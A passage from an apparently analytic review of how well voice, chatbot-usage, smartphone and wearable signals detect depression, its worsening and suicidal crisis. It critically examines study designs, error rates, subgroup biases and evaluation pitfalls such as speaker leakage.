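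The case managers had read the PHQ-9 aloud during each call, so the recordings contained the answers. Annotators marked where the questions were asked, and the team covered those stretches with white noise and deleted them from the transcripts. Ellipsis adjusted its system on 1,336 calls for which it had the scores. It then estimated PHQ-8 scores for 671 calls from other people and received the actual scores only after submitting its estimates.

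On these blind calls the concordance correlation coefficient was 0.54. This coefficient measures how closely the estimates match the actual scores, whereas ordinary correlation measures only whether the two lie along a straight line. The formula is:

concordance = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (the spread) of the estimates and the actual scores, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A perfect match gives 1. If a detector scored everyone exactly ten points too low, the correlation would still be 1, but the concordance would fall to 72 ÷ 172, or 0.42, if both standard deviations were 6. Estimates that bunch around the average also lower the concordance, and giving everyone the same score brings it to 0. Unlike the AUC, the coefficient therefore penalises both the constant error and the bunching.

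The mean absolute error was 4.06 points. Judging from the spread of scores, predicting the average score for everyone would have produced an error of about 4.8, so the system reduced the error by roughly 15 per cent. The AUC for distinguishing people who scored at or above a cut-off from those below it was 0.85 at a cut-off of 5, 0.81 at 10, and 0.79 at 15 and at 20. (The abstract gives 0.83 as the highest value, but the results table has 0.85.) At the cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 72 per cent when the threshold was set to make them equal. The system would then flag about 273 of the 379 people who scored 10 or more, and about 82 of the 292 who scored less.

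This is a respectable result on ordinary telephone calls, which are much messier than laboratory recordings. But Karlin and colleagues report only the combined score, so we can't tell how much the voice contributed. The transcript alone might have done nearly as well. The language model also had the case manager's words, and most of the case managers were mental health professionals who may have responded to signs of depression themselves. Errors in separating the speakers sometimes interfered with removing the questionnaire, so some answers may have remained in the recordings.

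Like the model for Ash, the system gave severely depressed people scores that were too low. It also did worse for people from disadvantaged areas. Concordance fell from 0.61 among members from the least vulnerable areas to 0.44 among those from the most vulnerable, though the latter group had only 51 people. The published tables give an AUC of exactly 0.81 for all eleven subgroups of the blind set. This is hard to believe when concordance varied so much, so the concordance figures are probably the better guide.

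In 42 calls, the system's estimate and the questionnaire score differed by at least two severity bands. Karlin and colleagues had therapists listen to these calls without seeing either score, and the therapists agreed with the system twice as often as with the questionnaire. Some of the system's apparent errors may therefore be errors in people's questionnaire answers. But the researchers counted a rating one band away as agreement, which favours any system that tends to give middling scores.

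### Twenty-five seconds about the day

Kintsugi, another American company, made a tool intended to use only the sound. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them five dollars each. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. After many exclusions, the researchers had recordings from 14,898 people, and used 10,442 to train the tool and 4,456 to validate it. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. Kintsugi sought clearance from the American regulator, and has since closed and made its core work open source.

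The tool turns each recording into several sets of numbers. Some describe how the energy of the sound is spread across frequencies, and others come from data2vec, a general-purpose speech network. The tool also uses a speaker embedding, a numerical profile of a voice that software normally uses to tell speakers apart. A small neural network converts these into a score between 0 and 1. The tool reports signs of depression if the score is above 0.5631, reports no signs if it is below 0.4449, and recommends further evaluation if it is in between.

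Mazur and colleagues report a sensitivity of 71.3 per cent and a specificity of 73.5 per cent against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. These figures cover the 3,536 people who received a definite result and exclude the other 920, about a fifth of the validation group, whose results were uncertain. The table shows the estimated effect of including them, assuming that 45 per cent of them scored 10 or more, about the same share as in the whole sample.

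| Treatment of the 920 uncertain results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the study | 71% | 74% |
| Counted as not flagged | 57% | 79% |
| Counted as flagged | 77% | 58% |

The right row depends on what a clinic does with an uncertain result. If it gives everyone with an uncertain result a proper assessment, as the tool recommends, the last row applies and the clinic has many more healthy people to assess. If an uncertain result raises no alert, the tool misses more than four in ten of the people it is looking for. Mazur and colleagues state in a graphic summary of the study that the tool correctly identified depression in 71 per cent of people who had it, but this is true only of those who got a definite result. Kintsugi's documentation for a later model is clearer. It states that uncertain cases count towards neither figure, and that the model lets the user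 choose how many to allow.

In the supplement by Mazur and colleagues, people with uncertain results averaged 9.7 points on the PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 6.1, almost the same as the validation group as a whole (9.7 and 6.7). The uncertain group must therefore have included many people with hardly any symptoms and many with severe ones, not just people with borderline symptoms, so an uncertain result gives little information about how depressed a person is.

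The supplement also reports the scores of people the tool misclassified. Those it wrongly flagged scored 6.1 on average, so many of them had mild symptoms, and a clinician might not mind hearing about them. The misses are more worrying because the people missed scored 14.2 on average, and half of them scored 13 or more, well above the cut-off.

Women made up 69 per cent of the validation group but 78 per cent of the false alarms, while men made up 28 per cent of the group and 32 per cent of the misses. Sensitivity was 74 per cent for women and 59 per cent for men, and specificity was 69 per cent for women and 84 per cent for men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the tool may wrongly associate a masculine voice with a lower likelihood of depression, because fewer men are depressed. The figures fit this explanation, since sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total for both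 sexes. The tool seems to distinguish depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in men and women, but to give men lower scores overall. A lower threshold for men might correct much of the imbalance. Results for people aged 60 and over resembled those for men, with a sensitivity of 63 per cent and a specificity of 87 per cent.

Changing the threshold will not always help. Scimex's *AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes* (2026) describes a Brazilian study in which some models identified depression with over 91 per cent accuracy in women but only 78 per cent in men. Those models seem to have been worse at distinguishing depressed speakers from others when the speakers were men.

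### Recognising the speaker

Speaker leakage can let a detector score well on a test by recognising voices from its training data. Researchers often cut each recording into short segments and divide these at random between training and testing, so one person's speech ends up in both. If the detector has learned to link a particular voice to the label "depressed", it can label that person's test segments correctly just by recognising the voice.

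In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test data, using the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. They removed the interviewer's speech and cut the rest into 6,545 segments. For the test set, they took half of the segments from each of 38 participants, 714 in total. They then trained the same models on two sets of equal size. The first contained only segments from the other 151 participants. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the remaining 714 from the test speakers.

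| | No speakers in common with the test | Speakers in common with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training segments from the other 151 people | 5,117 | 4,403 |
| Training segments from the 38 test speakers | 0 | 714 |
| Total training segments | 5,117 | 5,117 |
| Accuracy of a fine-tuned wav2vec model | 58.74% | 97.65% |

The test and the amount of training data were the same, so the drop of 39 percentage points must come from whether the training data included the test speakers. The best model reached 98.31 per cent on speakers it had been trained on and 70.31 per cent on new ones. About 70 per cent of the participants were not depressed, so unless the 38 test speakers were an unusual mix, a program that always answered "not depressed" would have done about as well as the best model did on new speakers.

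The researchers also tested whether the models could identify speakers. The model in the table picked the right person out of 38 for 91 per cent of segments, compared with under 3 per cent for guessing. Yeh and colleagues tried to remove this ability with a training method that penalises the model for retaining information about identity. The model still recognised 67 per cent of speakers, and its accuracy on depression was 95 per cent for speakers in its training data but only 62 per cent for new ones. Another family of models could hardly recognise speakers at all, and their accuracy on depression improved much less when they had been trained on the same speakers.

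The shortcut may involve more than the voice. Each participant gave only one interview, so segments from the same person also share a microphone position, background hum and recording level. The experiment cannot separate these cues from the speaker's identity, though any of them would inflate the result in the same way.

A detector used to monitor patients may have learned to associate a particular patient's voice with depression. It could then keep giving the same answer after the patient recovers, which would make it useless for detecting a relapse. It might still appear highly accurate in a study with several recordings per patient if most patients stayed equally depressed during the study.

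The two company studies avoided this mistake by testing their systems on people who were not in the training data, but many other studies have made it. The review *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) kept 37 evaluations and excluded 32 because segments from the same speaker could appear in both training and testing.

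### What the microphone adds

Keeping speakers apart does not remove every shortcut. If researchers recorded more of the depressed participants in one room and more of the healthy ones in another, a detector could learn to tell the rooms apart. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for such effects by training classifiers on parts of recordings that should contain no useful speech. For depression, they used the E-DAIC interviews and compared classifiers trained on the full recording, its first second, and its silent stretches alone. The first second contained no speech in 84 per cent of the recordings and often contained the experimenter's voice in the rest.

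With wav2vec features, all three versions had a weighted F1 of 0.74 (the average of the two groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size), so including the participants' speech did not improve the score. This is only limited evidence against estimating depression from the voice, because the classifier did little better, with or without speech, than always answering "not depressed", which would score about 0.66 on these interviews. Some versions that used other acoustic features did no better than that. The experiment shows that silence can carry some information about the label, but not that background noise explains the much higher scores other researchers have published. Jouaiti and Ma say they have not identified the cues.

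The German clinics show more concretely how a signal can depend on where it was recorded. Both used a tablet on a desk in a quiet room, an iPad in Aachen and a Samsung in Oldenburg. In the negative story, average shimmer in Aachen was higher for patients (14.7 per cent) than for healthy people (12.7 per cent), as expected. In Oldenburg, the patients' average was also 14.7 per cent, but the healthy people's was 16.9 per cent. A detector that had learned in Aachen to treat high shimmer as a sign of depression would have tended to flag healthy people in Oldenburg rather than patients.

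Differences in recording conditions, which Menne and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, since a different microphone should affect patients and healthy people alike. The Oldenburg participants were also more than ten years older on average than those in Aachen, and the patients there were less depressed. Menne and colleagues consider timing and spectral measures more dependable than shimmer and jitter, but one of their main spectral measures, which describes the timbre of the voice, was also inconsistent between the sites. It was clearly higher in patients than in healthy people in Aachen and slightly lower in Oldenburg.

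In earlier work on the Aachen group alone, the researchers had separated patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.93. When they trained a speech model in Aachen and tested it on the 39 people in Oldenburg, the AUC was 0.63. The model flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy people. A model that used only age, sex and years of education reached 0.67. The sample is small and these figures are uncertain, but there is no sign that the speech model did better than the one using those three facts. The Beck Depression Inventory reached 0.82 alone and 0.83 with the speech measures added. Some of the authors work for ki:elements, the company whose speech software the study used, so they had no obvious incentive to find a poor result.

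### Evidence from other groups of people

Despite the poor result at one new clinic, there is evidence that the voice carries information about depression. The best comes from a later Kintsugi model, trained on about 863 hours of calls from some 35,000 people. Wiley and colleagues, who were independent of Kintsugi, ran it unchanged on the DAIC-WOZ interviews and on 219 interviews from E-DAIC. The AUC was 0.71 on both. Kintsugi had trained the model on calls made elsewhere, so it could hardly have relied on recognising these speakers or their rooms. The two collections are related, so this is closer to one successful test than two, but the test is fair and the result is clearly better than chance.

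Only 12 of the 37 evaluations reviewed by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues tested a model on a separately collected dataset. Three of these applied a finished model to a new group of patients recruited for a study, which is the strongest design. The reviewers gave their highest rating to work by Lin and colleagues on older people, which included smartphone recordings made in outpatient clinics and at home. Only three of the 37 evaluations took place in real-life settings. One tested a model across languages, and its performance dropped substantially.

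Among the 16 evaluations in the review that reported an AUC, the median was 0.86. The reviewers warn that small samples and a lack of outside testing inflate such figures. The review included only studies in which a clinician assessed depression, a stricter standard than a questionnaire. But many studies of this kind compare diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers. These two groups are easier to tell apart than people with mild or moderate symptoms, who make up much of a clinic's list.

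Wiley and colleagues then tried the Kintsugi model on pregnant women and found that its apparent accuracy depended on the questionnaire. The women, about 22 weeks pregnant, made several recordings online and completed both the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which was designed for new mothers. The model could use recordings from 136 of them. Its AUC was 0.510 against the PHQ-8, no better than guessing, and 0.645 against the Edinburgh scale. Both comparisons used the same women, recordings and model scores, so the choice of questionnaire alone accounts for the gap.

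The researchers attribute this to the PHQ-8's questions about sleep, appetite and tiredness, which pregnancy affects whether or not a woman is depressed. The Edinburgh scale puts more weight on feelings. The model's scores correlated most strongly with answers to the question about crying (0.26) and hardly at all with the physical symptoms on the PHQ-8. If the researchers are right, the model detects audible distress, while a high PHQ-8 score in mid-pregnancy often reflects the physical effects of pregnancy.

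This explanation is plausible but not well established. Wiley and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. The difference of 0.135 between the two AUCs has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.248, so the true difference could be very small. Of the 17 questions, only the one about crying had an association that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The online form also replaced the Edinburgh scale's answer options with a generic set, so the scale's usual cut-offs may not apply.

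The type of speech seemed to matter too. Against the Edinburgh scale, the model's AUC was 0.653 when the women talked about their pregnancy, 0.597 when they talked about another subject and 0.544 when they read a set text aloud. Wiley and colleagues point out that the model was trained on spontaneous speech about personal experience, so reading aloud was the task least like its training data. The model may also respond partly to what people say, because Kintsugi built it from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition network, and that information disappears when everyone reads the same text. The three results overlap too much to settle the matter, but they are a reason to doubt that a detector without a transcript relies on tone of voice alone.

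Even a model trained on pregnant women did no better than chance. The researchers' model combined acoustic measures with information about each woman's postcode area, and its AUC was 0.494 on the 316 women in the main analysis. They tested every combination of four speaking tasks and four definitions of depression, and no result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Their sample was far smaller than Kintsugi's and their acoustic measures were simpler, so a better model might still detect depression in this group.

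A clinic would have trouble noticing a failure like this. According to Wiley and colleagues, the Kintsugi model's scores have much the same distribution whether it is working reasonably well or performing no better than chance. To detect the failure, the clinic would have to compare the scores with a suitable assessment of its own patients. Software could at least warn that the recordings are unfamiliar, because a simple classifier distinguished the pregnancy recordings from the DAIC interviews with an AUC of nearly 0.9, far better than any model in the study detected depression.

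## Recognising worsening from repeated estimates, usage and phone data

A clinician who already knows that a patient is depressed mostly needs to know when the patient gets worse. Researchers tested nearly all the detectors described so far on severity at a single moment, and a detector that measures this well can still fail to track how one person's severity changes over time.

A detector that can rank people by severity may still fail to detect worsening, for two reasons. First, it may rely on lasting differences between people, such as how readily they talk about their feelings or how hoarse their voice is. These differences can help rank people if they happen to go together with depression, but they hardly change from month to month, so they can't show that someone has relapsed. Second, detecting a change means comparing two scores, and both contain errors.

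### How much change is noise

Psychotherapy researchers often use the reliable change index to judge whether two questionnaire scores differ by more than measurement error would explain:

reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores in a comparable group of patients. The reliability of the questionnaire, r, is the correlation between two sets of scores from people whose condition has not changed, and it would be 1 if there were no random error. The typical random error in one score is SD × √(1 − r), and the formula includes a 2 because both scores contain this error. If errors follow a bell curve, only about 2.5 per cent of people who have not changed will get an index above 1.96, so researchers usually count a rise beyond that point as real.

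For example, with an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.87, the formula's denominator is 3.06, so a six-point rise gives an index of 1.96. Values like these can produce a rule like that of the NHS talking-therapy programme, which counts a six-point rise as reliable deterioration.

The same reasoning applies to a detector, but its errors are larger. The model for Ash was off by about 4 points on average. If its errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times that, or 5 points. If the software estimates someone's score twice and the two errors are unrelated, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points. About 24 per cent of people who have not changed would then seem to have worsened by 5 points or more.

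The two errors may well be related, though, for example if someone always plays down their problems. The part they share cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If a person's errors correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 5 × √(2 × 0.5), which is 5 points, and about 16 per cent of unchanged people will seem to have worsened.

| Correlation between a person's two errors | Standard deviation of the error in the change | False alarms, alert at a 5-point rise | False alarms, alert at a 10-point rise | True 5-point rises caught, alert at a 10-point rise |
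|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points | 24% | 8% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 points | 6% | under 0.1% | 6% |

An alert at 5 points catches half of the true 5-point rises in every row, because the errors are as likely to push the estimated rise below the threshold as above it. With unrelated errors, raising the threshold to 10 points cuts false alarms to 8 per cent but catches only about a quarter of those rises. To reach an index of 1.96, the estimated score would have to rise by 14 points, about half the PHQ-9 scale.

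Nobody knows which row describes the model for Ash, because Tieleman and colleagues tested it only once per user. The correlation may not be very high, since Ishikawa and Duke's detector gave the same people very different estimates depending on which part of an interview it processed. A week of talk about sleepless nights and a week of talk about a job application might likewise produce different scores for someone whose depression has not changed. Even a high correlation would not be enough, because a detector that always gave the same person the same score would miss every real case of worsening.

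The table also makes the favourable assumption that estimates rise point for point with the true score. The model for Ash gives estimates that are too close to the middle of the scale. Judging from its errors at the two ends, people whose questionnaire scores differ by 10 points get estimates that differ by only 4 or 5. If this also holds for one person over time, a true rise of 5 points would appear as a rise of little more than 2.

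Tieleman and colleagues suggest that a service could pass a case to a human when a user moves from one severity band to the next. They point out that 88 per cent of the model's estimates were within one band of the questionnaire score. But only 183 of the 422 estimates (43 per cent) were in the right band, so a one-band change between two estimates will often be an error.

Checking for worsening every week raises the chance of a false alarm. If software compares each of the next 12 weekly estimates with the first one, and the errors are unrelated, about 70 per cent of people who have not changed will cross the 5-point threshold at least once. Comparing the average of four weekly estimates with the average of the next four reduces false alarms to about 8 per cent and still catches half of the true 5-point rises. But this takes two months, and someone whose depression is getting worse may need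 help well before then.

Developers could also train a model to predict the change itself. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Mullick and colleagues did this for adolescents, using data from phones and Fitbit wristbands. The root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was 2.83 points for the PHQ-9 score and 3.21 points for its weekly change. Subtracting two estimates with unrelated errors of 2.83 points would have given an error of 4.0, so predicting the change directly seems to help. The change was still harder to predict than the score, however, and if scores usually moved by only two or three points in a week, predicting no change would have done about as well.

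### Falling behind the expected course

Therapists who use routine outcome monitoring compare each patient's symptom scores with the usual course of recovery. To build the monitoring system, developers group many past patients by starting score and average each group's scores at each session. Each group's average forms an expected-recovery curve, which typically falls quickly at first and then levels off. The developers then set a boundary above each curve, at a distance that depends on how widely past patients' scores varied. If a new patient's score is above the boundary at a given session, the system marks the patient as "not on track".

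*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of Ash, followed 299 American adults for up to a year, all with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The average PHQ-9 score was 15.5 at the start, 10.8 after six weeks, 10.2 after ten weeks and 9.4 after a year. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, another holds advisor shares in it and the fifth received a research grant from it.

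The standard deviation at six weeks was 6.0, so if scores followed a bell curve, the highest-scoring fifth would be above about 16 points. If a clinic set its boundary there, a user who had started at 15 and now scored 17 would be marked as not on track, although a two-point rise is far too small to count as reliable deterioration. (A real system would use only patients with similar starting scores, whose later scores would be less spread out.) The warning can come earlier because a patient who has barely worsened can still be flagged if others in the same position would normally have improved by then.

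A warning of this kind therefore means something different from an alert about deterioration, and the clinician needs to know which they have received. Of the 217 participants in the pilot who completed the PHQ-9 at six weeks, 5 (2.3 per cent) had deteriorated. But Hull and colleagues also used a statistical model to group all 299 participants by the course of their symptoms, activity and social support, and it placed 171 (57 per cent) in a non-responding group.

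The accuracy of such warnings depends on where the boundary lies and how accurate the scores are. A system that used estimates from conversation would compare one estimate with a fixed boundary, so the detector's error would enter once instead of twice. Even so, with an error SD of 5 points, an expected score of 11 and a boundary of 16, the system would wrongly flag about 16 per cent of people whose true score was exactly as expected. It would also miss about 21 per cent of those whose true score was 20. Tieleman and colleagues cite evidence that warnings from routine outcome monitoring can reduce deterioration and dropout in psychotherapy, and they propose conversation-based estimates for the same purpose. But those benefits depend on warnings being right often enough for therapists to trust them, and the existing evidence comes from patients who fill in questionnaires.

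The curve can also be wrong if patients who stop answering differ from those who continue. Hull and colleagues found no significant link between patients' starting scores and whether they completed the questionnaires. But in the app trials that Hamitouche and colleagues reanalysed, people whose depression did not improve stopped answering sooner. A curve built from the remaining answers would fall too steeply, and the system would mark too many later patients as not on track.

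### Time of day and amount of use

An agent's log records when and how much someone uses it, and software can analyse this without processing message content. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected, people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 had 14.2 per cent of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7 per cent for people with lower scores.

This difference is modest. If night use in each group followed a bell curve, the gap would correspond to an AUC of about 0.60. But the best text-based detector in the same study reached only 0.591, so the time of day may be about as informative as the word counts. The gap also held up better over short periods than the gap in pronoun use. In the two weeks before the survey, the night-time shares were 14.5 and 9.4 per cent. Adjusting for age, gender, time zone and amount of use made almost no difference.

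Sehgal and colleagues could not tell why people were using ChatGPT at night. They mention insomnia and anxious rumination, which could point to depression, but also shift work and caring for others, which would not. They also compared different people, so their results do not show that a person's night use increases as their depression worsens. That seems plausible, and a change of habit would probably be more informative to a clinician than the habit itself. A message sent at 3 am is more concerning from someone who has always slept at that hour than from a nurse who works night shifts. Nobody has yet tested this on chatbot histories with repeated questionnaires.

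The two groups used ChatGPT about equally often, with a median of 101 conversations among the higher scorers and 106 among the others. The higher scorers did not have longer conversations either. Among people who had used ChatGPT in at least six different months, however, the higher scorers had more months in which over 5 per cent of their conversations were about mental health. A detector that added up recurring themes across months might therefore pick up a pattern that no single conversation shows, but it would need access to what people wrote as well as when they wrote it.

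People also differ widely in how much they write. During the first six weeks of the Ash pilot, participants sent an average of 82 messages a week, with a standard deviation of 102 and a median of 51. Software that compared one person's messages with another's could mistake a normal week for a crisis or for someone having almost stopped writing.

### What heavier use means

The Ash pilot is more useful here than the ChatGPT study, because its participants completed the PHQ-9 every two weeks for the first six weeks. Hull and colleagues combined active days, minutes of use and words written in each two-week period into one measure of engagement, which captured 88 per cent of the variation in these closely related figures. They examined how engagement related to the change in PHQ-9 score over the same two weeks, allowing the relationship to differ between the three groups their statistical model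 found.

| Group | People | Difference in PHQ-9 change for each extra standard deviation of use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-responding | 171 | +0.82 points |
| Improving | 111 | −0.48 points |
| Rapidly improving | 17 | −2.02 points |

A plus sign means that heavier use went with a less favourable change in depression. The study's main text gives −1.30 and −2.84 for the two improving groups, but its full results show these are differences from the non-responding group. Adding each to that group's effect of 0.82 gives the figures in the table. The resulting effect for the improving group, −0.48, is small and may not differ reliably from zero.

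Heavier use thus went with improvement in some people and a lack of improvement in others. The three figures nearly cancel out when weighted by group size, leaving about +0.2 points. If a service detects only that a user has started writing more, it has almost no basis for judging whether they are getting better.

Knowing the user's group would help, but the researchers assigned people to groups partly using the same PHQ-9 scores whose changes they wanted to explain. Some difference between the groups was therefore likely from the start, and a service could not use the result for a new user whose scores it did not have. The direction of cause is also unclear. People in the non-responding group may have used Ash more in the weeks when they felt worse, which would be a useful signal, or heavy use may not have helped them. The study had no control group that could separate these explanations.

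### When a user goes quiet

Silence is even harder to interpret than heavy use. Someone may stop writing because they feel better, because the app bores them or because they are too depressed to use it. In the Ash pilot, 99 per cent of participants used the app in the first two weeks, 72 per cent in weeks 5 and 6, and 54 per cent in weeks 7 to 10. Only 35 per cent used it in the second half of the year. An alert triggered by silence would eventually have flagged most participants.

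Most of these silences were probably not relapses. At twelve months 185 people filled in the PHQ-9, but only 106 participants had used Ash in the preceding six months, so at least 79 of the 185 had not used it in that time. Hull and colleagues do not report these people's scores separately, but the average for all 185 was 9.4. If the 79 had gone back to the original average of 15.5, the other 106 would have had to average about 5. It is more likely that many of the silent users were doing fairly well. The study included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it provides no evidence about those who completed none.

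There is weak evidence that depression sometimes worsens after people stop using a chatbot. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 people talk to role-playing companion chatbots for a week and then stop for a week. Among ten participants grouped as mildly distressed by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety, PHQ-8 scores fell during the week of use and rose again afterwards. Deng and colleagues describe this rise as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but the test statistic they report (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which would make the rise quite compatible with chance. The participants also stopped because the study required it, so the result is of little use for understanding users who stop on their own.

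A service could learn more from a user's silence by also considering what came before it. A user whose last three estimates were falling before they stopped writing is a different case from one who stopped in the middle of a bad week. Data like Ash's could be used to test this, but the published studies have not done so. For now, the simplest way to find out why someone has stopped writing is to ask them, although some will not answer.

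### Phones and watches

A phone or smartwatch keeps recording when its owner stops talking to the agent. It can measure movement, sleep, heart rate, calls and screen use, all of which may change when someone becomes depressed. Many studies have tried to detect depression this way, but their methods vary so much that their results are hard to compare. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (Alam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of people with diagnosed mental disorders and found wide differences in devices, definitions of measures and methods of analysis.

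Most of these studies are too short to show much about worsening. Amin and colleagues looked for studies published from 2012 to 2022 that followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks, and found nine among almost 13,000 search results. Six reported that they could predict depressive episodes or symptom severity, with accuracies between 81 and 91 per cent in the four that gave a figure. By the reviewers' count, only one study distinguished between states of depression such as worsening, relapse and recovery. None checked whether its predictions stayed reliable over time.

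Even that one success is uncertain. The review first attributes it to a study of sleep in medical interns, but then describes a different study, in which Fitbit sleep measures were associated with worsening over the following two weeks. An association can be statistically clear across a large group but far too weak to justify an alert about one patient.

The high accuracies need the same caution. The 91 per cent came from a 12-week study of phone data by McIntyre and colleagues, which identified people with clinically significant symptoms and so again measured severity. Amin and colleagues judged its analysis insufficiently rigorous. A study by Lee and colleagues came closer to what a clinic would want, because it used light exposure, steps and sleep to predict whether people with depressive or bipolar disorders would have a mood episode within the next three days. It reported an AUC of 0.937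 for depressive episodes, a striking result that would be very useful if it held up in new patients over several years.

A more recent study shows how a model can seem to predict change while relying mostly on something else. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of smartphone data from 95 adults in South Korea. Clinicians rated each person's depression on the Hamilton scale at the start and the end. The model classified whether the score had risen, fallen or stayed the same with 70 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.74.

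The model also used each person's starting score. That score itself helps predict the change, since someone who starts at zero cannot improve and a high score can fall further than a low one. When Kim and colleagues removed the starting score, the AUC dropped to 0.57 and accuracy to 47 per cent, the same accuracy as always answering "unchanged".

This was a hard test for the phone data, because hardly anyone was depressed. The average starting score was 2.5, and anything up to 7 counts as no depression. Only 16 people got worse, by 2.4 points on average. Many of these changes may have been ordinary variation in the ratings, which no sensor could predict. In an exploratory analysis, 14 people who used their phones a lot, mainly in the daytime and at regular hours, improved by 1.9 points on average, while 26 people with low and irregular use stayed about the same. Regular habits may be worth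 studying in depressed people, but a group of 14 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Comparing people with their own past

All these signals vary so much between people that it makes sense to compare each person with their own past. The simplest personal baseline is an average. If someone has rated their depression at about 8 out of 20 for two months, a reasonable guess for tomorrow is 8, and sensor data are useful only if they improve the prediction.

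Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*. They recruited 15 adults with recurrent depression through a university hospital in Frankfurt and followed them for up to a year. Every evening, the patients rated two core symptoms, low mood and loss of interest, from 0 to 10. A smartwatch and a phone recorded their movement, heart rate, sleep, calls and app use, and the patients also made short voice recordings. Eleven patients supplied enough data for the analysis.

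The researchers built separate models for each patient from 130 measures. They trained each model on at least 60 days of data and tested it on up to 30 later days, then repeated this from different starting points. The models never used future data, which made the test stricter than one that mixed days from the whole year at random. The baseline always predicted the patient's average rating from the training period.

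Linear models beat this baseline in 8 of the 11 patients. Random forests, which can capture more complicated relationships, also beat it in eight, seven of whom were the same patients. Neither method worked for two patients. The useful signals also differed between patients. Measures of movement mattered for most, heart rate was important for two and app use stood out for another. In four patients, gaps in the recordings helped the linear model, so missing data can be informative for some people. This is the best support so far for paying attention when a user stops responding, although not wearing a watch is different from not answering a chatbot.

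In six of the eight patients for whom the linear model worked, it reduced the average error by less than a quarter of a point on a 20-point scale. The largest reduction was 1.23 points, in a patient whose average from the training period predicted the later ratings very poorly. Before the study, Schreynemackers and colleagues had set a target for the models of explaining at least 30 per cent of the variation in ratings with an average error below one point. No patient's model met both conditions, so they replaced the target with a statistical test of whether the model beat the baseline at all. They acknowledge that beating the baseline does not make a prediction clinically useful.

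Even the small gains may not all come from the sensors. The models also had the date and the time since the study began, which the baseline lacked. If a patient was slowly recovering, a model could follow the trend from this information alone, and the linear models relied on it more than the random forests did. Comparing the models with the patient's average over the past week would have been a harder test, because that average also follows slow trends and can be calculated without data from a watch.

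The study does not show how well the models would have detected a relapse. It measured average error over all days, most of which may have been uneventful. A model can do well on those days and still fail in the week when a patient gets worse. Schreynemackers and colleagues identify this as a question for later work. They also warn that the link between behaviour and mood can change with treatment, the seasons or life events. For example, someone who walks less in January may be depressed or may be avoiding the cold.

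A personal model also needs at least 60 days of daily ratings before it can make its first prediction, and probably more from time to time as the patient's life changes. Four of the 15 patients did not provide the 90 days of ratings that the study required, although they had volunteered for a year of monitoring. A detector built this way requires patients to fill in a form every evening at first, even though passive detection is supposed to help with people who do not fill in forms.

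## Recognising suicidal crisis in a conversation

A suicidal crisis leaves no time to collect months of personal data. The evidence may be one sentence in a conversation about something else. Averaging over many messages makes a severity estimate steadier, but it could hide that sentence.

Conversations about suicide or self-harm are also rare, even in an app that many depressed people use. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only 6. A detector that never raised an alert would have classified 99 per cent of them correctly, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a crisis detector.

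### An early detector for patients' messages

Developers worked on this problem before chatbots became widespread. Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, lets patients message their clinicians, and some patients asked for help in a crisis this way. Staff took more than nine hours on average to respond, according to the company's own analysis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector that Cerebral built to find urgent messages. Most of its authors worked for Cerebral.

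The detector first discards every message that contains none of the phrases on a list compiled by experts. It then uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each remaining message describes a crisis, defined as suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence. If the probability is above 1 per cent, the software alerts a team of crisis specialists. The specialists reviewed each alert before anyone contacted the patient, and staff still read the messages that raised no alert.

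In October 2022 the detector processed 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients, and about one in 180 was a true crisis message. It raised roughly 820 alerts, or 26 a day, and two thirds were correct. The daily median time before a specialist looked at a crisis message ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. The nine-hour figure is an average for chat messages in general, so the comparison is loose, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain it.

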